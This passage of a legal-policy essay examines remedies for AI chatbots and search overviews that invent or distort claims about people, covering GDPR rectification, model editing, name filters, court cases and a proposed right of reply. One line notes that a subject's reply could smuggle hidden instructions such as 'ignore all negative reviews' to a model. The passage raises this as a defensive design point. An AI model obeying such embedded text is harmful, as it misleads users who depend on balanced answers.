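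Binns and Edwards reject all three arguments. GPT-4 processes "Müller" as a single unit, and models represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "Müller" after "Thomas" can refer to a particular footballer. Encrypted text is also unreadable to people, but it is still personal data for anyone who holds the key. A pattern of language can contain a fact about a person, as when "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is often followed by "Obama".

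Binns and Edwards do accept the Hamburg argument for some people with no online presence. If a model's training data contains nothing about a Mia Müller, the model might still write that she lied, because it associates "Mia" and "Müller" with other people who lied. They agree that such a sentence may not refer to anyone. By this reasoning, the less training data there is about Estwick, the weaker her claim that the model itself holds false information about her.

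The exception applies only when nothing in the conversation identifies a particular person. If the manager asks about "Nora Estwick, the water consultant who worked on the pumping station", the answer is about her even if every detail is made up. She would have a stronger case for challenging the answer than for challenging the model itself.

### Why model memory is hard to correct

Correcting a database is fairly simple because its operator can find every query that returns a false record, change the record, and check the results. A language model accepts any text as input, small changes in wording can produce a different answer, and its output is partly random. A developer therefore can't test every question that might lead to the false statement about Estwick.

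Knowledge editing is the method closest to rectification. Binns and Edwards describe researchers who found where a model computes a particular fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and altered the parameters involved. The model gave the new location even when the question was reworded to ask about a "famous 300m wrought-iron lattice tower". A later version of the method could insert tens of thousands of facts, although edits may make the model worse at other things.

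Editing a model suits a false statement that it produces consistently. It is less useful for an invented one that changes each time, like the three different dissertation titles chatbots produced for Kalai. If one answer contains a claim that Estwick committed fraud and the next a claim of tax evasion, there may be no single stored "fact" to change.

To erase a person's data, a developer could retrain the model without the documents about them, but that is costly. "Machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of chosen documents from an existing model, is cheaper. In one set of tests that Binns and Edwards cite, the model's performance fell heavily as it forgot the first 0.8 million documents, but little further as the total rose to 3.3 million. They infer that hundreds of thousands of requests could noticeably damage a model. For comparison, Google handled about three million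 right-to-be-forgotten requests for its search engine in five years.

Unlearning might work best for people who appear in enough documents for a model to know about them, but few enough that removing all the documents is practical. Binns and Edwards think Binns is in this group. Estwick, with one site and two press mentions, may be too obscure for a model to have learned anything worth removing. Binns and Edwards also suggest that developers could do more for people who suffer worse errors, so a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction would justify more effort than a wrong job title.

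These methods were at an early stage in 2024, and the figures come from research models rather than commercial chatbots. But testing every possible question will remain difficult however good the editing becomes.

A retrieved answer is easier to correct because its sources have web addresses. Estwick can ask the forum to delete the false post, or ask a search engine to stop returning the thread for searches of her name. Once the index updates, the next answer has to draw on other pages, without any change to the model. But if the same post is on five forums, she needs each of them to delete it. Binns and Edwards also point out that a model can summarise an accurate page wrongly or add something from its training.

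### Name filters

Developers have often chosen the cruder solution of blocking a person's name. Binns and Edwards describe the case of Alexander Hanff, who found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead and asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, OpenAI installed a filter that stopped ChatGPT from responding to prompts that mentioned him. Hanff replied that a filter was not erasure and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, which it does not seem to have done.

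In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had earlier named Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. It had also accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment with no apparent basis.

A filter on Estwick's name would stop the chatbot from repeating the invented conviction, but it would also block her qualifications, her fees and her forty projects. A manager who asked about her would get an error message, while a question about her competitor would still get a helpful paragraph. The filter would also block answers about anyone else named Nora Estwick, and the chatbot might be unable to summarise an accurate article that mentioned her. A question about "the consultant on the pumping station project" could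 still get past a simple filter and produce the false claim.

A filter also hides true criticism. If the former client's complaint were justified, Estwick could use a filter to keep the next client from learning about it.

### The complaint over Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In March 2025 noyb, a European privacy organisation, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to noyb, he had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was all false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Such details make it hard to argue that the answer did not refer to a specific person.

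OpenAI had by then changed ChatGPT to search the web when users asked who someone was, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

The complaint raises the question of whether an organisation corrects false information by only making it less likely to appear. Holmen benefits from the change as long as ChatGPT searches the web, but the model could repeat the story if it answers from memory. An earlier noyb complaint, which Binns and Edwards mention, sought rectification of a much less serious error, a wrong date of birth.

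### Two publishers and an AI Overview in Munich

The most detailed court decision on false AI answers so far concerns two publishing companies in Munich. When users typed the name of the companies' online shop, Verlagshaus24, into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026, searching for both terms produced an AI Overview that said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, accused it of luring customers into subscriptions, and linked it to unrelated companies. A second version also accused it of billing for phone calls that never took place. Both versions cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

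The companies' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A later version of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. For a person in MacIsaac's position, a warning like this would be more useful than a name filter, because users would learn which facts belong to whom.

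The companies sought an injunction, and the Munich Regional Court I granted most of it on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. In the judgment, LG München I (2026), the court addressed four main defences:

| Google's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The overview only displays other people's information, so Google is liable only if it ignores a report of an obvious violation. | The overview is Google's own statement. |
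| Users know that they must check AI text, and they can follow the links. | The overview reads as a complete answer, and a chance to check it does not excuse a false statement. |
| Bad reviews and forum posts support the claims. | Reviews by unknown users do not prove that a claim is true. |
| The text has changed, so there is no risk of repetition. | The system could produce it again, and Google had not given a binding promise to stop. |

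The court classed the overview as Google's own statement partly because it answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages for statements those owners had never made, so they might have no remedy if Google were not responsible. The court added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

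Google may no longer repeat the banned claims in such overviews, and each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany. The court refused to ban two other claims. One was that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. They had not disproved it, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other was a general accusation that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, which the overviews did not contain and readers could at most have inferred.

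Data protection law did not affect the result because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Estwick could use it in her own name, but a consultancy with ten employees could not use it to correct an answer about itself.

The judgment is preliminary, and a higher court could reach a different conclusion. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judgment was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal.

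Other German courts have been more favourable to Google, though on different facts. PPC Land (2026) describes a September 2025 decision in Frankfurt, where plastic surgeons had challenged an AI Overview about a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview but dismissed the case because the text, read as a whole, was not false.

On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court considered AI texts that recommended cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court ruled that Google was not using the company's trademarks as part of its own advertising. The texts largely followed the search results, and each statement had a supporting link. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. But together they suggest that a provider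 is safer the closer its answer stays to its sources.

English law is less settled. According to Binns and Edwards, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. But in 2009 an English judge held that Google was not the publisher of search snippets that attached words like "scam" to a company, because software had produced them automatically. Binns and Edwards doubt that courts would still accept this reasoning, since companies design and tune their algorithms for commercial purposes. A Canadian court has followed the reasoning, but an Australian court has rejected it.

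### Claims in the United States and Canada

American claimants usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault. A private person must show at least negligence. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard to prove about software. Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for their users' content, is less of an obstacle. According to Binns and Edwards, most scholars think it does not cover text that a company's own model generates.

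| Claim | Alleged falsehood | Main legal obstacle | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host embezzled money | Fault, harm and whether anyone believed it | A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Fault | The parties settled in August 2025, with no finding by a court |
| Starbuck v. Google | False statements about the same activist, including about sexual assault | Fault, and showing that anyone believed the statements | He sued for $15 million in October 2025 |
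| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | Fault | The company sued in March 2025 |
| MacIsaac's complaint against Google | A musician had a conviction for sexual assault | Whether Google counts as the publisher | The First Nation that cancelled his concert apologised publicly, but MacIsaac says that Google did not apologise to him |

Only the Walters case led to a ruling on whether the AI company was liable. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact, since ChatGPT had given warnings and the journalist soon established that the claim was wrong. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered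 any loss.

Warnings about AI errors therefore helped OpenAI in Georgia, while a similar argument failed for Google in Munich. This is partly because the Georgia court was considering one journalist who checked the answer, whereas the Munich court was considering anyone who might read an overview at the top of a results page. The utility manager falls somewhere between the two, since he might check a claim that Estwick has a conviction or might just hire someone else.

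Wolf River Electric has a stronger argument about harm than Walters did, because it says customers cancelled contracts after reading the false claim. Its account and the claims in Starbuck's suit against Google are still allegations, and Starbuck's settlement with Meta does not establish that Meta broke the law.

MacIsaac can also point to a specific loss, the cancelled concert. A Canadian court would have to decide whether the old reasoning about search snippets also protects AI summaries. The Munich court's reasoning would favour him, because the articles about the other man presumably never accused MacIsaac of anything. In law, conflation is much like fabrication, because a true claim about someone else is still false when a system applies it to MacIsaac.

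### Whether an opt-out affects a claim

An AI company might argue that Estwick caused the error herself by closing her site to crawlers. The Munich court did not consider crawler opt-outs, but this defence would probably fail under its reasoning. The court held Google responsible because Google controls the system and could have compared the overview with the pages it used. A company that cannot read Estwick's site can still check whether any page it did read mentions a conviction.

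She would not have to prove that her opt-out was harmless either. A German injunction of this kind does not depend on fault, so the court considers the statement's content and lawfulness, not why the software produced it. In the United States, where fault matters, the cause of the error could become part of the argument. An operator might look careless if its system failed to open her site and answered confidently anyway.

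An opt-out could matter more under the GDPR, which requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. A company might argue that it had no reasonable way to know her current fees because she had refused its crawler. That argument becomes much weaker once she sends the company the correct fees and asks for rectification, which she can do without opening her site to the crawler.

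The opt-out has a larger effect on how well a correction works in practice. OpenAI's change helped Holmen because ChatGPT began searching for pages about him. If Estwick's site and the newspaper both block ChatGPT's search crawler, the same change might replace an invented conviction with the forum's accusation.

### How the three answers fare

| Remedy | Invented conviction | False claim from the forum | True but one-sided summary |
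|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR claim about model memory | Good in principle, but hard to carry out | Good in principle, but hard to carry out | Weak |
| GDPR claim about a retrieved answer | Good | Good if she can show that the claim is false | Weak |
| Injunction, on the Munich court's reasoning | Good | Good if the answer presents the claim as fact | Usually none |
| American defamation suit | Possible if she can prove fault and harm | Possible if she can prove fault and harm | Usually none |

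The false claim from the forum is a harder case than the invented conviction because it has a source. "Estwick billed a client for a survey she never did" is false, but "A forum user says that Estwick billed for a survey she never did" accurately reports the post, so a company could argue that there is nothing to rectify. Attributing the claim to the user would not necessarily protect the company under English law, since people who repeat a libel can be liable for it.

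The Munich ruling helps Estwick if the system presents the accusation as fact. Some of the banned claims, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries, might have come from customer reviews. The court banned them anyway because they were damaging and Google had not shown they were true. It noted that the overview had put them in its own words, so the result might be different for an answer that quotes a named source and makes clear the claim is unproven.

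Calling her "a fraud" may also count as an opinion rather than a statement of fact. German law protects even harsh and poorly argued opinions, but the protection weakens when an opinion rests on false facts. This is why Google lost on the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices. If the former client's complaint were partly true, Estwick would find it harder to get the word banned than to get the story about the survey corrected.

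The one-sided summary falls largely outside both bodies of law. As LG München I explains, people must normally tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones. An implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid drawing it from the text. A manager who reads three sentences about a complaint and one about forty projects might decide that Estwick is unreliable, but that is his own opinion, and the court will not ban an answer for leading him to it.

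Data protection law comes slightly closer to offering a remedy. Depending on why an organisation uses their personal data, the GDPR lets people have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. Estwick could argue that a description of her career is incomplete if it omits most of it. But every short answer leaves things out, and the company could reply that the manager had asked about complaints.

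Courts have good reasons to be cautious about ordering a fairer summary. A judge would have to decide how many of the forty projects to mention and how many words the complaint deserves, and consultants with worse records than Estwick's would ask for the same treatment.

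## Proposals for a right of reply to AI answers

A right of reply lets people publish their own reply alongside a statement about them. The original statement stays up, and no court has to decide beforehand who is right, so a judge would not have to decide how many of Estwick's forty projects a fair answer should mention. Many countries require newspapers or broadcasters to publish such replies, and almost 20 years ago legal scholars were debating whether to extend the requirement to search engines. Very few proposals, if any, address AI answers, so most of the design has to be worked out from the older rules.

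### The right of reply in the press

Under France's unusually generous press law of 1881, anyone a newspaper names or otherwise identifies can demand that it print their reply, even if the article was accurate. They have three months to ask, and a daily paper must then print the reply within three days, free of charge. The reply can be as long as the article, up to 200 lines. For broadcasts, French law allows a reply only if the content is defamatory, according to *Le régime juridique du droit de réponse sur internet* (2006).

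German press laws allow replies only to statements of fact. Estwick could therefore answer a newspaper's claim that she billed for a survey she never carried out, but perhaps not its opinion that she is "a fraud". The person replying does not have to prove that the statement was false, and the newspaper may comment on the reply in the same issue only if it limits its comments to facts.

Article 14 of the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that most Latin American countries have joined, provides a right of reply to "inaccurate or offensive statements" in legally regulated media. It leaves the details to national law.

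The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, first recommended a right of reply in 1974. Its *Recommendation Rec(2004)16* (2004) updated the principles for online media. The recommendation is not binding, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Committee of Ministers* notes that countries may rely on self-regulation instead of legislation.

| Rule | What a person can answer | How fast | Where the reply appears |
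|---|---|---|---|
| French press law | Any article that names or identifies them | Three days for a daily paper | Same place and typeface as the article |
| German press laws | Statements of fact about them | Next issue not yet ready for printing | Same part of the paper and same typeface |
| American Convention | Inaccurate or offensive statements that injure them | Left to national law | Same outlet |
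| Council of Europe recommendation | Inaccurate facts that affect their personal rights | "Without undue delay" | Same prominence, as far as possible |

The most important difference for Estwick is in the second column. All four rules would cover an invented conviction if a newspaper printed it. Only the French press law clearly covers a true article that spends half its length on one complaint. Defamation and data protection law barely cover AI answers of that kind.

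### Online media and the failed French amendments

The Council of Europe's recommendation does not fit AI answers well. It defines a medium as a means of communication for the "periodic dissemination to the public of edited information", as quoted in Press Gazette's *Online Publishing* (2005). A chatbot writes its answer on demand for one person, and no editor reads it first.

France's 2004 law on the digital economy is broader. It gives a right of reply to anyone named or identified in an online service that communicates with the public. It defines such communication as data, other than private correspondence, sent at an individual's request. Estwick could argue that this covers an AI Overview, which anyone who types the same search may see. A chatbot company would have a better defence, because a conversation with a chatbot looks more like private correspondence.

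The implementing decree, *Décret no 2007-1527 du 24 octobre 2007 relatif au droit de réponse* (2007), also makes an exception for services on which people can respond directly. The exception makes some sense for a forum, where Estwick can post under the accusation and later readers will see both, but not for a chatbot. If she types a correction into ChatGPT, it appears only in her own conversation, and the utility manager will never see it.

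In September 2023 two groups of French deputies proposed identically worded amendments to remove the exception, which they argued had made the right of reply largely useless on social networks. The amendments would have required networks to provide an easily visible way to request a reply. The publisher of the post would have had three days to add the reply or face a fine of €3,750, and the reply would have stayed up as long as the post did.

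The National Assembly rejected *Amendement no 733* (Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2023). The official record lists *Amendement no 261* (Belluco, Taché and colleagues, 2023) as "non soutenu", which means that nobody moved it in the debate. Both amendments would have put the duty on whoever wrote the post. That would work for the former client's thread, but not for an invented conviction in an AI answer, because it has no human author.

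Another proposal, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 834*, dealt with people who learn of a post too late. It would have started the three-month period when they knew or should have known about the post, with a limit of one year. AI answers make this problem worse because Estwick cannot see what a chatbot told the manager.

### Why an American law would probably fail

A Florida law once gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that had attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it in 1972 after the Miami Herald printed editorials against him, but the paper refused to print his replies. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. It held that the government may not tell editors what to print, and worried that papers would avoid controversial subjects if criticizing a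 candidate could oblige them to print a reply.

Five years earlier, the Court had upheld a similar duty for broadcasters in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*. A radio programme had attacked the author Fred Cook, and the regulator ordered the station to give him time to respond. The Court reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, the government could attach conditions to a licence.

It therefore matters whether an AI company is more like the newspaper or the radio station. *Reforming the Law of Reputation* (Pasquale, 2015) discusses *Langdon v. Google*, in which a federal court answered this question for search engines. Christopher Langdon wanted to force Google to carry his advertisements, some of which attacked China's government. The court compared Google to a newspaper, relied on *Tornillo* and dismissed the claim.

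Pasquale, an American law professor, agrees that Langdon should have lost but thinks the comparison was wrong. He argues that top search results are scarce and that Google controlled most of them, which made it more like a broadcaster in 1969. He also accuses Google of opportunism for presenting itself as a speaker when people challenge its rankings and as a mere conduit when they sue for defamation.

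The scarcity argument is weaker for chatbots, since the manager can choose among several. AI companies would also find it harder to call themselves conduits, because their systems write the text. The Munich court held Google liable because an AI Overview was Google's own statement. In the United States, however, the same finding would work against Estwick by helping the company argue that nobody can force it to add her words to its own. A voluntary scheme would avoid this problem.

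### An asterisk on search results

Pasquale first proposed a right of reply for search engines in a 2006 article. People whom a dominant search engine's results portrayed unfairly or inaccurately could, in some circumstances, add an asterisk to those results that linked to their own response. A later essay, *Asterisk Revisited*, describes a fictional man, Xavier Hollidayly, whose search results are all negative opinions or mistaken accusations. The asterisk would not remove or rerank any results.

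James Grimmelmann, another law professor, objected in *Don’t Censor Search* (Grimmelmann, 2007). Grimmelmann accepted that an asterisk was less intrusive than deleting results, because it "answers bad speech with more speech", but gave several reasons against requiring it:

- Search engines exist to help users find what they want, not what someone else wants them to see.
- A compulsory format might discourage better solutions, such as software that automatically puts a page in context.
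- People would abuse it. Grimmelmann asked whether George W. Bush could put an asterisk on every progressive blog, and suggested that some people would change their name to "Cheap Mortgage" to get onto a popular results page.
- The owner of the offending site is a better target, because they usually know more about the content and whether it is false.

The last objection is much weaker for AI answers. It still applies to the forum's false claim about the survey, which Estwick can ask the forum to remove, but not to an invented conviction, which no site contains. The concern about users' choice is also weaker, because someone who reads a finished answer has already let the system choose the sources.

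Grimmelmann's prediction about context was partly right. AI systems can now compare sources and point out disagreements, but only among the pages they can read. One version of the Munich overview, for example, warned readers not to confuse the publisher with another company.

The risk of abuse remains the most serious objection. When critics argued that such requests would overwhelm Google, Pasquale answered that a very profitable company could hire people to review them or pass them to a non-profit body. As a precedent, Pasquale cites false advertising in the United States, where non-governmental bodies quickly resolve 95% of problem cases. That figure may not apply to personal disputes, because advertisers usually keep evidence for their claims, while an anonymous forum user may have none.

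Google tried something similar in 2007, when it let people respond to some of the Google News stories about them. The experiment shows that a company can add replies to other people's text without a law requiring it, but fixed articles are much easier to answer than text that changes with each request.

Grimmelmann's essay also discusses a proposal by the law professor Orin Kerr to remove Section 230's protection from any page that a site allowed search engines to index. Applied to AI crawlers, this rule would give the forum a reason to block them from the thread about Estwick, instead of leaving it open while more careful sites block them. Grimmelmann replied that many sites would withdraw from search altogether, and honest complaints would disappear along with malicious ones.

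### Current proposals for AI

Most recent proposals about harm from AI answers concern liability or protection for users. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure "a user", and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. In Estwick's case, the user is the manager rather than Estwick herself, and his loss, if he hires a worse consultant, would be hard to prove.

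In Britain, the libel lawyer Paul Tweed has asked Parliament for "specific and immediate legislative intervention" to protect reputations from AI, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). The post predicts that courts would find a remedy under existing law for a claimant with a good case. *Governing AI Search*, a set of proposals from the European non-profit AI Forensics, considers how far rules on moderating online platforms could extend to AI search.

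The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the organisation's media committee adopted in December, does not mention a right of reply. The organisation has nevertheless recommended one for the press since 1974. In the *Reply to Recommendation* (2016), its Committee of Ministers still supported an effective right of reply and thought that technology could improve it.

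The note warns that AI systems can spread false information about journalists and politicians, and that summaries "with misleading emphases" can damage an author's reputation. A reply could address this kind of harm, but the note's recommendations on redress concern other matters. It suggests that people should be able to have AI impersonations of themselves removed. It also recommends that governments ensure effective remedies for those whose freedom of expression an AI system unduly restricts, and that they consider collective redress for harm to society.

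It then lists possible mechanisms. Users should be able to stop using a product, switch to an alternative and download their data. Regulators should be able to suspend a product until its provider fixes it. Individuals should be able to get a meaningful explanation of how the technology was used, evidence of how it operates, and help reaching a court or ombudsperson. The explanation might help Estwick find out where an accusation came from, but nothing on the list would show the manager her reply.

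The omission arises partly because the note deals only with freedom of expression and leaves privacy to later work, and European human rights law usually treats reputation as part of private life.

### What the reply would answer

A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, so everyone knows what the reply is about, but an AI system may mention the survey to one manager and leave it out when answering another. The guidance note calls this an "audience of one".

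A reply could instead be attached to a recurring claim. Estwick would identify the claim, such as "she billed for a survey she never carried out", and the company would test how often it appears in its system's answers by asking a standard set of questions many times, since a few attempts could miss it. If the claim appears in 10% of answers, 20 attempts will miss it about 12% of the time, and if it appears in 5%, about 36% of the time. The company should therefore also accept a saved answer as evidence, though screenshots are easy to fake and it may need to check them against its own records.

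Once the company accepts the reply, it has to decide when its software should show it. If the reply denies an accusation, it is better to show it only when the answer repeats the claim. Showing it whenever someone asks about Estwick would be simpler, but a manager who had never heard of the survey would read her denial and start to wonder whether the accusation was true.

Even a fairly accurate detector would sometimes show the reply beside an answer that doesn't contain the claim. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers about Estwick contain the claim, and that the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would show her reply correctly 45 times and needlessly 19 times. About 30% of the people who saw the reply would learn of the accusation from it. The software should therefore show a reply only when a match is very likely, even if it misses more cases.

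A one-sided answer needs a different trigger because it contains no specific false claim. The reply could appear whenever an answer discusses complaints about Estwick, and it would supply the missing context: "I have completed forty projects for water utilities since 2011. One client complained." This is closer to the French press rule than the German one. It also gives the subject more room for self-promotion, so the reply should be short and limited to verifiable facts.

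Neither version reaches people who have already read an answer. A newspaper's reply reaches many of the people who read the original article, but the next person to ask a chatbot is probably not the one who read the earlier answer. A company could add a notice to the manager's saved conversation, but it would have to search users' private chats for Estwick's name to find it. Such a search is hard to justify for a disputed invoice, though it may be reasonable when an answer falsely claims that someone was convicted of murder.

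### Who is replying

Soon after the Council of Europe adopted its 2004 recommendation, Dan Brickley, who worked on web standards, asked how a website could tell a reply by the person criticized from one by a spammer. The danger is greater with AI answers, because an impersonator's statements could be presented as Estwick's to every future client. Her former client could even submit a false confession in her name.

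If a nurse has a website, she can prove that she controls it by adding a code to her domain's public settings. No crawler has to read her pages, so this works even if the whole site is closed to crawlers. If she has no website, she could use an official identity check or a confirmation from an employer. The company would need only the result of the check, not a copy of her passport.

However, a second Nora Estwick, who breeds horses in another county, could pass the same identity check if it verifies only a name. A reply therefore needs details such as an occupation and a town, and the software should show it only with answers about the right person. Otherwise, the system would create new confusion between people who share a name.

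### How the reply appears and how long it stays

Pasquale's asterisk was a link, which takes up almost no space. It can lead to a site that is closed to AI crawlers, because robots.txt does not stop the manager from opening a page in his browser. But he may not click it, since he asked a chatbot to avoid reading several pages.

The AI system could instead summarise Estwick's reply within its answer, which would read more smoothly. But she would then depend on the same system to describe her denial accurately, and the false quotations attributed to Shambaugh show the risk of that.

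A short, exact quotation is safer. It should appear in a labelled box next to the claim, with a link to any longer response. Ordinary software, not the language model, should insert the text so that the model can't reword it. This also prevents a dishonest subject from using a reply to give the model hidden instructions, such as "ignore all negative reviews".

The French press rule lets a reply run to 50 lines even when the article was shorter, but a chatbot's whole answer may be only 100 words. A limit of about 40 words would be enough to deny one claim and give a reason. The company should be allowed to add a response, but only a factual one, as is the rule for German newspapers. If a court has ruled against Estwick, the manager needs to know that too.

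Under the French online rules, a reply stays up as long as the statement it answers. For an AI system, the reply would stay up as long as the system's answers contain the claim, which could be years if the claim comes from model memory. The company should test again whenever it releases a new model. It should also ask Estwick once a year whether her reply is still accurate, since a statement that her fees are £600 a day could itself go out of date.

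### Powerful and dishonest subjects

*Council of Europe insists on right of reply*, from the digital rights network EDRi, reported the objection that the 2004 recommendation might force the administrator of a human rights organisation's website to give space to the spokesperson of a military dictatorship, who could dispute facts that nobody can verify. The same objection applies to a right of reply to AI answers. Britain and Slovakia reserved the right not to apply the recommendation to online services.

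An AI version could be worse, because one successful request would affect every answer that makes the claim. It could also favor politicians with press offices, who could file hundreds of replies when a private person might struggle to file one. The simplest safeguard is to exclude governments, political parties and large companies, which have other ways to be heard. Individual politicians are a harder case, because they can be harmed by false accusations like anyone else, but voters need criticism of them without a denial attached to every sentence. A reasonable compromise would be to let them answer only false statements of fact, and only a few at a time.

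In the French debate, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no CS33* would extend the right of reply to anti-racism associations when an online post attacks people because of their origin or religion. Similarly, a union or professional body could file replies to AI answers for members who don't know how. But if organisations can reply on behalf of large groups, the number of possible replies grows quickly.

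No rule about the size of a reply can stop a subject from lying in it. If Estwick did bill for a survey she never carried out, she can still deny it in 40 words. The press has always accepted this risk, because the accusation stays next to the denial and readers can weigh them. The label should make clear that nobody has checked her statement. The former client should also be able to respond once, pointing to evidence such as the invoice, and the exchange should end there.

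AI companies might also avoid dealing with replies by refusing to discuss anyone who has filed one, for example by blocking Estwick's name. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Tornillo*, that newspapers might drop controversial topics to save space. A law or a voluntary code should rule out such blocking, because a consultant whom the chatbot will not discuss is worse off than one whose denial appears next to an accusation.

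### When correction is better than a reply

A reply would be a poor remedy for an invented conviction. A reply such as "Nora Estwick denies having a conviction for fraud" makes her sound suspicious and suggests that there is something to dispute. She should ask for rectification or erasure instead, and the company should stop making the claim. A reply might still help while the company works on the correction, since what a model has learned is hard to change.

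A right of reply is more useful for the forum's claim about the survey. To have the claim corrected, Estwick may have to show that it is false, and proving that a survey took place three years ago could be difficult if the client disputes her records. She wouldn't need that proof to reply, and the company could still report that the accusation exists, which matters if the accusation is true.

A reply adds most when the answer is one-sided, because rectification offers Estwick little in that case. The reply gives the manager a reason to ask a second question, though it does not make the answer balanced, since Estwick is only one source and has her own reasons for leaving things out.

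### A reply from someone whose site is closed

Estwick could publish her reply on her own site, but if the site blocks AI crawlers, the systems that repeat the accusation may never read it. Shambaugh was in roughly this position. An llms.txt file would not help, because a program has to fetch that from the site too. The alternatives differ mainly in how much of her site she has to open to crawlers and who decides whether her reply appears.

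| Where she replies | Must she allow crawling? | Who decides whether the manager sees it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own closed site | No | Nobody, unless the manager visits the site | AI systems that obey her opt-out cannot use it |
| One open page on her site | Yes, for that page | The AI system's search and ranking | It may lose to the forum thread |
| Under the forum thread | Not on her own site | The forum, then the AI system | The system may select only the accusation |
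| A form at each AI company | No | Each company | She must find and complete many forms |
| A shared registry | No | Each company that uses the registry | It works only if companies join |

The forms already exist in some places, but three weeks after the Munich publishers first complained, Google was still asking them for more information.

A registry would let Estwick submit one short statement to an independent body, which would check her identity and pass the statement to every participating company. She would license it only for display next to answers about her, not for training. She could then respond to what AI systems say about her without also letting AI companies use her pages, two decisions that are now tied together. Someone hiding from a violent former partner could correct a false claim without revealing a website, employer or address, although the registry would then need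 something other than an occupation and a town to distinguish that person from others with the same name.

The registry would create a privacy risk, because a list of people who have denied accusations would also reveal the accusations. It should not be open to the public or to search engines. If companies sent it a name every time someone asked about a person, the registry's operator would learn whom users were asking about. Companies could instead download the whole list each day and look for matches on their own computers. That would protect users but create more copies of the list, so the contract would have to forbid any other use, and someone would have to audit compliance.

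Companies might join voluntarily if doing so reduced complaints and lawsuits, but they might also stay away because showing replies would draw attention to how often their systems repeat disputed claims. A law could require participation in Europe, at least from the largest companies, but participation would probably have to remain voluntary in the United States because of *Tornillo*.

### Estwick's forty words

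Suppose that Estwick keeps her site closed and a friend sends her an AI answer that mentions the survey. She adds a code to her domain settings to prove who she is, gives her occupation and town, and submits this statement to the registry:

"I carried out the survey in March 2023 and sent the client my report that April. Both the report and the invoice are on my website."

The registry checks that the statement is short, factual and about her, but does not check whether it is true. If the companies follow the French timetable, they have three days to start showing it.

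A week later the utility manager asks a chatbot whether Estwick is reliable. The answer repeats the forum's accusation, and her statement appears beneath it, in her own words, with a link. Her opt-out does not affect browsers, so he opens her site and reads the report. He may decide that the client was wrong, or he may notice that the invoice for the two-page report is £9,000.

If he asks only what she charges, the answer does not mention the survey, so her statement doesn't appear. The chatbot may still rely on the forum for her fees, because her statement replies to only one claim and she has not opened anything else to AI crawlers. She could file a second statement with her current fees, but a registry that accepted every such detail would soon fill with advertisements.

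If he uses a chatbot from a company that has not joined, he sees the accusation without her reply.
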